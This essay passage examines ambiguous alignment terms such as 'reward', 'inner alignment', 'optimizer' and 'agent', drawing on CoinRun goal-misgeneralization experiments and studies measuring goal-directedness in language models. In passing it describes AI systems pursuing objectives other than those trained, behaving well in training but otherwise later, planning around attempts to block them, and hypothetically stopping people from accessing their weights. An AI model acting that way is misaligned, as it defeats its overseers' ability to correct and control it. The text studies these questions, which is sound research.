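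### When an ambiguous word does harm

Several senses of a word can coexist for a long time without causing trouble. A birdwatcher and a geneticist may define "species" differently and still agree about every bird in the garden. The ambiguity matters when someone relies on two senses at once. If one survey counted a country's bird species by interbreeding and another, ten years later, counted them by ancestry, the second total could be higher even if no new birds had arrived, and it would be a mistake to report that as an increase.

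"Gene" can mislead people in the same way. The order of the units in a stretch of DNA specifies the order of amino acids in a protein, so biologists say that the gene codes for the protein. People then speak of genes that code for height or shyness. A gene may well affect a person's height, but only through a long series of causes that includes diet, and it contains no description of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with President Nixon's order to cover up the Watergate break-in, which led to his downfall but wasn't an order to bring it about.

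These mistakes have the same form as the one Carnap found in Hempel's argument about confirmation, where "confirms" changed its meaning between two steps. We can look for them by numbering the senses, as in the subscript gambit, and checking whether the whole argument works with a single sense. If it doesn't, the argument needs evidence that whatever has the first property also has the second. Sometimes that evidence exists. Biologists often have it for rival definitions of "species" in animals, and when they do, they can safely keep using one word.

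Phenylketonuria shows what can happen without such evidence. The disease is innate in the sense that people inherit the mutations that cause it. If a doctor concluded that it must also be innate in the sense that nothing in the environment can prevent it, she would let a child suffer brain damage that a special diet could have prevented. But calling the disease innate does no harm if the doctor still prescribes the diet.

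## Banning and splitting terms in AI alignment

AI researchers have an extra source of trouble with words because they name the things they build. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL.

It usually helps to name a part of a program for its purpose. Someone who calls a routine SORT knows what sorting is and can check whether the routine does it. But in 1976 nobody knew how to make a program understand a story, so a researcher who called the program's main loop UNDERSTAND was assuming what he needed to prove. McDermott advised him to call the loop G0034 and see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 did some part of understanding. He could also call it NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER, which at least describes what it does. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's,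 such "wishful mnemonics" were one of three main mistakes that McDermott found in AI research.

A name like G0034 has no connotations, whereas the longer name describes the researcher's theory, so readers can ask whether finding intersections in a network amounts to understanding. The name UNDERSTAND had discouraged that question. McDermott thought that ambitious names could also hurt the people who chose them. He joked that if researchers had called mechanical translation "word-by-word text manipulation", they might still be getting government money.

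In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher Alex Turner quoted McDermott at length and applied the complaint to his own field. Turner's list of suspect terms includes "agent", "optimal", "inner goal" and "reward", and even "training" and "learning".

"Reward" is the clearest example of the problem. In reinforcement learning, a training program gives a system a number after it acts, then adjusts the system to do more of what led to high numbers. Calling the number a reward suggests that the system wants it, as a dog wants a biscuit. Turner thinks rewards shape an AI system but that the system probably won't pursue them. He prefers "reinforcement", which he considers imperfect but less misleading.

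Suppose someone argues that training rewards a system for good answers, so a powerful system will seek reward. In Turner's preferred terms, the argument is that training reinforces whatever led to good answers, so a powerful system will seek reinforcement. The conclusion may still be true, but the new wording makes it easier to see that it needs support.

Turner also believes that much of the case for expecting AI accidents comes down to "subtle word games", and his readers resisted this much more than his complaint about names. He thought, for example, that an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra relies heavily on the word "reward", and that without it, favouring particular guesses about which goals a system will have is harder to justify. One reader disagreed, saying the argument would still hold if Cotra replaced the word with a description of what causes reinforcement. They could test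 this by rewriting her argument that way and checking each step, which would tell them more than judging the word in general.

Some of Turner's substitutes are very long. For "optimal", he suggests "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations", and says people can learn to compress such a phrase into a single concept. They probably can, but then they have a new shorthand, and Yudkowsky warned that a new shorthand soon lets people skip the details again.

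### Two meanings of "inner alignment"

Turner's list includes "mesa objective", which researchers introduced while trying to replace an earlier suggestive name, "optimization daemons". In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) thought the old name made the things it described sound too human.

To train a neural network, developers choose an objective, which scores what the network does, and run an algorithm that searches for parameters that score well. The resulting network may itself search through possible plans for ones that score well by some objective represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", and call its objective the mesa-objective.

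This gives developers two separate problems. The outer alignment problem is to choose a training objective that matches what they want. The inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective match the training objective. A network that doesn't search has no mesa-objective, so on this definition it can't have an inner alignment problem. A bottle cap can't have one either. It keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but only its designer searched for a good way to do that.

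Hubinger and colleagues imagined training a system to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Throughout training, a system that aimed for doors would score the same as one that aimed for anything red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the trained system might navigate skilfully to the red objects, in which case its abilities would have carried over but the intended objective would not.

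One can describe this failure without mentioning search, and some researchers began to use "inner alignment" for any failure that fits the description. Paul Christiano used it for a system that behaves well in training but tries to do something else in some new situations. In 2020 Hubinger tried to restore the narrower meaning and proposed "objective robustness" for the broader idea. After a reader noticed that his definitions of "intent alignment" and "outer alignment" referred to each other, he changed the definition of "intent alignment". *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* called the scheme clever but suggested changing that definition again and adding the term "inner robustness".

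Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system which searches will have a coherent objective, but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one. Their definition was an explication in Carnap's sense, and they chose it because they expected it to be fruitful. Researchers who doubted it would be had a reason to prefer the broader meaning.

### The agent that ran past the coin

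Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the broader kind of failure in CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a network on thousands of levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the network still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

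The network's success rate can hide this, because the character often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a network trained in much the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained network was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

Is this an inner alignment failure? Langosco and colleagues don't put the question in numbered words, but we can apply Chalmers' subscript gambit to it ourselves:

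- Inner misalignment₁: the network searches for actions that score well by an objective of its own, and this objective differs from the training objective.
- Inner misalignment₂: in a new situation, the network competently pursues something other than what training rewarded.

Suppose Maya says that the CoinRun network is an inner alignment failure, and Leo says that nobody has shown this:

| Claim about the CoinRun network | Maya | Leo |
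|---|---|---|
| It avoids obstacles but runs past the coin | yes | yes |
| It has inner misalignment₂ | yes | yes |
| It runs an internal search | doesn't know | doesn't know |
| It has inner misalignment₁ | doesn't know | doesn't know |
| It is an "inner alignment failure" | yes | not shown |

Maya and Leo disagree only in the last row, so their dispute is verbal. Little depends on which label they use, unlike with "AGI" in a contract. Langosco and colleagues avoided the dispute by stating that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization. They added in a footnote that the two failures might be equivalent under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization.

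Two other people might disagree about whether the network searches. Numbering the meanings wouldn't resolve that, because they disagree about what the network computes. They would have to find out whether it represents several possible moves, predicts where each would lead and picks the best, or has only learned to jump at gaps and otherwise keep going right. Watching it play ordinary levels might not be enough, since both kinds of network could play those equally well.

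They might also disagree about how a more capable system would behave. A network that has only learned habits may get stuck in a level unlike any it has seen. One that plans routes to the far end could find a way through, and could also plan around someone's attempt to block it. People who worry about very powerful AI therefore have reason to keep a separate term for misalignment₁. But developers who want the character to get the coin can make progress without settling any of these disagreements. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much rarer when they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

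Misalignment₂ is itself ambiguous, because it assumes that we can say what the network is pursuing. The CoinRun network had one part that chose actions and another that estimated how much reward was coming. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable to see whether the character would stop there. The character reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time, although the reward estimates were highest just before the wall. The network's actions fit the goal "keep moving right", but its estimates fit "reach the wall".

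They also ran an experiment much like the imaginary one with the red doors. They trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The network pursued the wrong goal if its designers wanted it to reach lines, but not if they wanted it to reach yellow things. Until the designers specify which they meant, its choice can't be counted as a mistake.

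### What counts as an optimizer

Whether the CoinRun network has misalignment₁ depends on whether it is an optimizer, and people use "optimizer" in several ways too. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski replied to Hubinger and colleagues by proposing to split the term.

A selection process can try many options, get a score for each and keep the best, while a control process gets only one attempt. Someone planning a delivery round can have a program compare thousands of routes before the van leaves, and trying a bad route uses only computing time. A heat-seeking missile has to correct its course as it flies because it can't start again, and each correction affects what it can do next.

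The difference matters for measuring optimization. Yudkowsky had suggested measuring it by how small a target a process hits among all the possibilities. For the delivery program, the possibilities are the routes it could list, but for the missile they are paths it never took, so someone has to decide which of those paths to count.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection. Demski thought it left out some powerful systems, such as plants, which achieve complicated things without any apparent search. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint counts a physical process as an optimizing system if some part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target states, from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances. This definition does not depend on how the system works inside.

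In this table, the columns on search and control mostly follow Demski's discussion, and the last column applies Flint's definition to the same things:

| | Searches internally | Controls by feedback | Converges on a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | no | no | no |
| Marble in a bowl | no | no | yes |
| Thermostat and its room | no | yes | yes |
| Plant | no | yes | yes |
| Heat-seeking missile | probably not | yes | yes |
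| Chess program | yes | yes | yes, against weaker players |

The marble meets Flint's definition because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side, and does so again after a nudge. The definition doesn't require guesses about what happens inside a system, which is useful for neural networks that nobody understands well. But it also covers many things that nobody worries about, so someone who is afraid of "powerful optimizers" still has to say which property makes them dangerous.

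Demski found his distinction between selection and control hard to state exactly. He first considered saying that selection processes get perfect feedback on each option, but training algorithms for neural networks often have to work with imperfect feedback. He then considered saying that in selection, earlier choices don't affect how good later ones are. But a gambler choosing among slot machines doesn't change the machines by playing them, and Demski still counts the gambler's problem as control because every pull costs money. Finally, he tried saying that only the end result matters in selection, but natural selection has no end result, since every generation has to survive.

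Demski came to suspect that he had described two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. A chess program selects when it compares possible moves and controls when it tries to win the one game it is playing. He admitted that he was probably still somewhat confused. In Carnap's terms, he was still clarifying the explicandum.

One reader of Turner's essay would rather taboo "optimize" altogether. People would instead have to say which feedback loop raises or lowers some quantity, when the loop operates, whether its effects change over time and what else it affects. This works well for the CoinRun network. During training, a loop ran in which the network played and the program scored it and adjusted its parameters. No such loop ran in the levels with the moved coin. "The system optimizes for coins" was therefore true of the training process but may never have been true of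 the network.

### Measuring goal-directedness

We may be able to tell whether a system acts as though it had a goal without knowing whether it searches. Langosco and colleagues tried a method that compares two explanations of an agent's path through a grid: the agent was heading for a particular square, or it was following fixed instructions. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a simulated agent was pursuing a goal when it went to where its target used to be. The probability was about 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck after starting from a different square.

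Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a similar measure in 2024. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) explains it with a mouse in a maze. The mouse is directed towards getting cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves by assuming it is trying to get cheese in the best possible way. A mouse that wanders at random scores lowest, and one that always takes the single best turn scores highest.

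Rajcic and Søgaard think that measures of goal-directedness can't be objective. Suppose a mouse is in a maze and someone removes the cheese. Every route is now equally good for getting it, so we can't tell a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that isn't. Even with cheese in the maze, the mouse might want that piece, any piece, or just something to eat. Similarly, a language model's goal might be to stop people from getting access to its weights, and it would be just as hard to say exactly what counts. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reflects only how well a formal model fits a system.

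That conclusion seems stronger than the examples support. They show that it makes no sense to call a mouse goal-directed without naming the goal and the other goals it is being compared with. But once someone specifies two possible goals, such as cheese and food in general, it is a matter of fact which one better predicts what the mouse does when offered a carrot.

A different problem is that a system may fail because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. A beginner at chess who tries hard and loses makes moves that are difficult to predict from the best way to win, so on MacDermott's definition the beginner is not very directed towards winning. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted a concept on which the beginner does well. They defined goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and abilities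 to achieve a given goal. Their measure compares how well a model does with how well it could do:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible two-block tower. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and a model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by about a tenth of the block's height. Suppose two random blocks would make a 15 cm tower, and the model could reach 18 cm by measuring as carefully as it can, but it actually reaches 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or two-thirds.

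To estimate what a model was able to do, the researchers had it measure a single block as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 times which blocks it would choose if it made errors of that size. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others, 30 times each with three, four and five blocks.

Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

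Goal-directedness in this sense also differed from success. No model did perfectly at planning and building two towers of equal height while random accidents disturbed the work, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did nearly as well as their abilities allowed. The measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring the blocks early may be pursuing another goal effectively.

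In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate mistakes about the world from a lack of direction by looking inside a model. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids one step at a time towards a goal square. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which varied in size and number of walls.

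They also trained a classifier to decode what the model represented at each square from its internal activity. The resulting maps were correct for roughly 70% of squares and tended to put the goal near its true position but not exactly on it. Of the steps that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded maps. The model might have been heading for the goal but slightly wrong about where it was.

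This is an ingenious test of the idea, but the evidence is still weak. In an open grid, two of the four possible steps are often equally good, so some of the model's mistakes would match the decoded map by chance. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's steps better than the decoded map did. The experiment also did not establish that the model uses the map. The researchers changed the model's choices only when they altered its internal activity in every layer at once. Altering single layers at the positions where they had read the map had no effect.

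Another part of the experiment illustrates the ongoing dispute over what a system's goal is. When the model needed a key to open a door on its way, it always fetched it. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps were towards it. We could say that the model had a second goal of collecting keys, or that it had one goal and was easily distracted. Both descriptions fit these runs. To choose between them, we would need to know what the model does when fetching the key puts it at a disadvantage.

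Anyone who calls a system "goal-directed" could therefore mean that a goal predicts its behaviour, that it uses its abilities fully, or that its steps make sense given what it represents. As with other constructs, people can keep one word for all three if the measures agree. Everitt and colleagues began to check this. The models they tested ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in much the same order by how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. But these tests all measure one of the three ideas, and no study seems to have compared all three on the same models.

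### Doing without "agent"

Researchers often explain why AI might be dangerous by describing an agent that pursues its goals too well. In *Tabooing ‘Agent’ for Prosaic Alignment* (2019), Hjalmar Wijk tried to explain the danger without referring to agents, goals or optimization. In his account, developers search through a huge number of possible models until they find one that passes their tests. The tests can cover only a small fraction of the situations in which people will use the model, so it may do something unwanted in the rest. It may fail benignly, by doing something random or stupid that has little effect on the world, or malignly, by doing something competent but unwanted that could be catastrophic.

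Wijk illustrates malign failure with a robot for clearing garbage dumps. It passes every test in simulation, then clears the first real dump by building tiny machines that eat garbage and copy themselves, and these go on to consume the Earth. The robot's only skill is building these machines, so it hasn't planned to harm anyone and couldn't adapt if someone tried to stop it. The story is deliberately far-fetched, but it describes a disaster that people might overlook if they thought only about agents with bad goals.

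Wijk then reintroduces agents as a hypothesis. If developers favour simple models and test them in a wide enough range of situations, perhaps most models that pass will work by choosing whatever best serves some internal goal. This would be a reason to treat agents as the central problem. Wijk thinks it would also be good news, because people who knew such a model's goal could predict what it would do. Wijk considers the hypothesis plausible enough to justify the usual focus on agents, but sees reasons it might be false.

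After the ban, Wijk's account of the danger still includes the idea of an agent, but as a claim that people can test instead of an assumption. One reader immediately questioned part of this claim, pointing out that finding a model's goal would require understanding its internal representations, which may be as hard as understanding any other neural network. The ban was also not quite complete, because a malign failure is a "competent" one, and it is difficult to say what the robot is competent at without mentioning something it achieves.

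### Which new terms caught on?

"Goal misgeneralization" has been the most successful of the proposed terms. Langosco and colleagues first called the behaviour of their CoinRun network an "objective robustness failure". They then adopted Rohin Shah's proposed term, partly to avoid having two names for one thing. The term also appears in the title of *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*. It lets people refer to misalignment₂ without claiming that anything searches. Unlike most proposed splits, it also came with a striking example that other researchers could reproduce.

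Demski's split has had a more mixed reception. More than two dozen later posts and comments link to his essay, the latest from March 2026. A topic page on the AI Alignment Forum, which Demski last edited in April 2021, collects several essays that build on it. But people kept saying "optimizer". And one researcher who always mentioned selection and control in discussions of optimization preferred in practice to distinguish searching inside a system from steering the world outside it, much as Hubinger and Flint do.

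Researchers also did not agree on what "optimization" means. *Defining optimization* calls finding a definition one of its research group's core problems, and says that people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it. Turner found something weird about researchers who worry about "goal-directed optimizers" without being sure what these are. But a vague word can point to a problem worth working on, as "gene" did, provided that people go on to look for something more definite.

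### Correcting arguments instead of words

One of Turner's readers made the best case for keeping the old terms. This reader uses "expectation" as mathematicians do, for a probability-weighted average, and doesn't want to add each time that no feeling of anticipation is involved. The reader suggested policing arguments instead of language. If someone relies on a misleading word to reach a false conclusion, a critic can replace the word and show which step fails. Until then, it is reasonable to assume that the speaker isn't confused.

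Another reader agreed that only a handful of people understand the arguments about AI risk well enough to avoid being misled by names, but thought essays like Turner's unfairly discredit those few. This reader believed a field's success depends much more on its best work than on its average work.

Turner replied that he generally objects to a word only after talking to people and finding that their reasoning has gone wrong in the way the word suggests. He also thought that loaded terms harm newcomers most, and estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours because of them. His advice was mainly about private thought, and he accepted that people may need the usual words to communicate.

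Correcting arguments works well when an argument is written out and its readers know the different meanings. Langosco and colleagues could safely write about a network's "goal" because they also said what they had not shown. Correction works less well in conversation. A third reader described trying to keep track of both what a speaker probably means and what the word would ordinarily mean, and going back when the two differ. This takes so much working memory that the reader can't do it when tired. The fallback is to interrupt whenever someone says "optimizer" and ask for a typical example. If one person answers "a chess program" and another "a thermostat", they know to sort out what they mean before going further.
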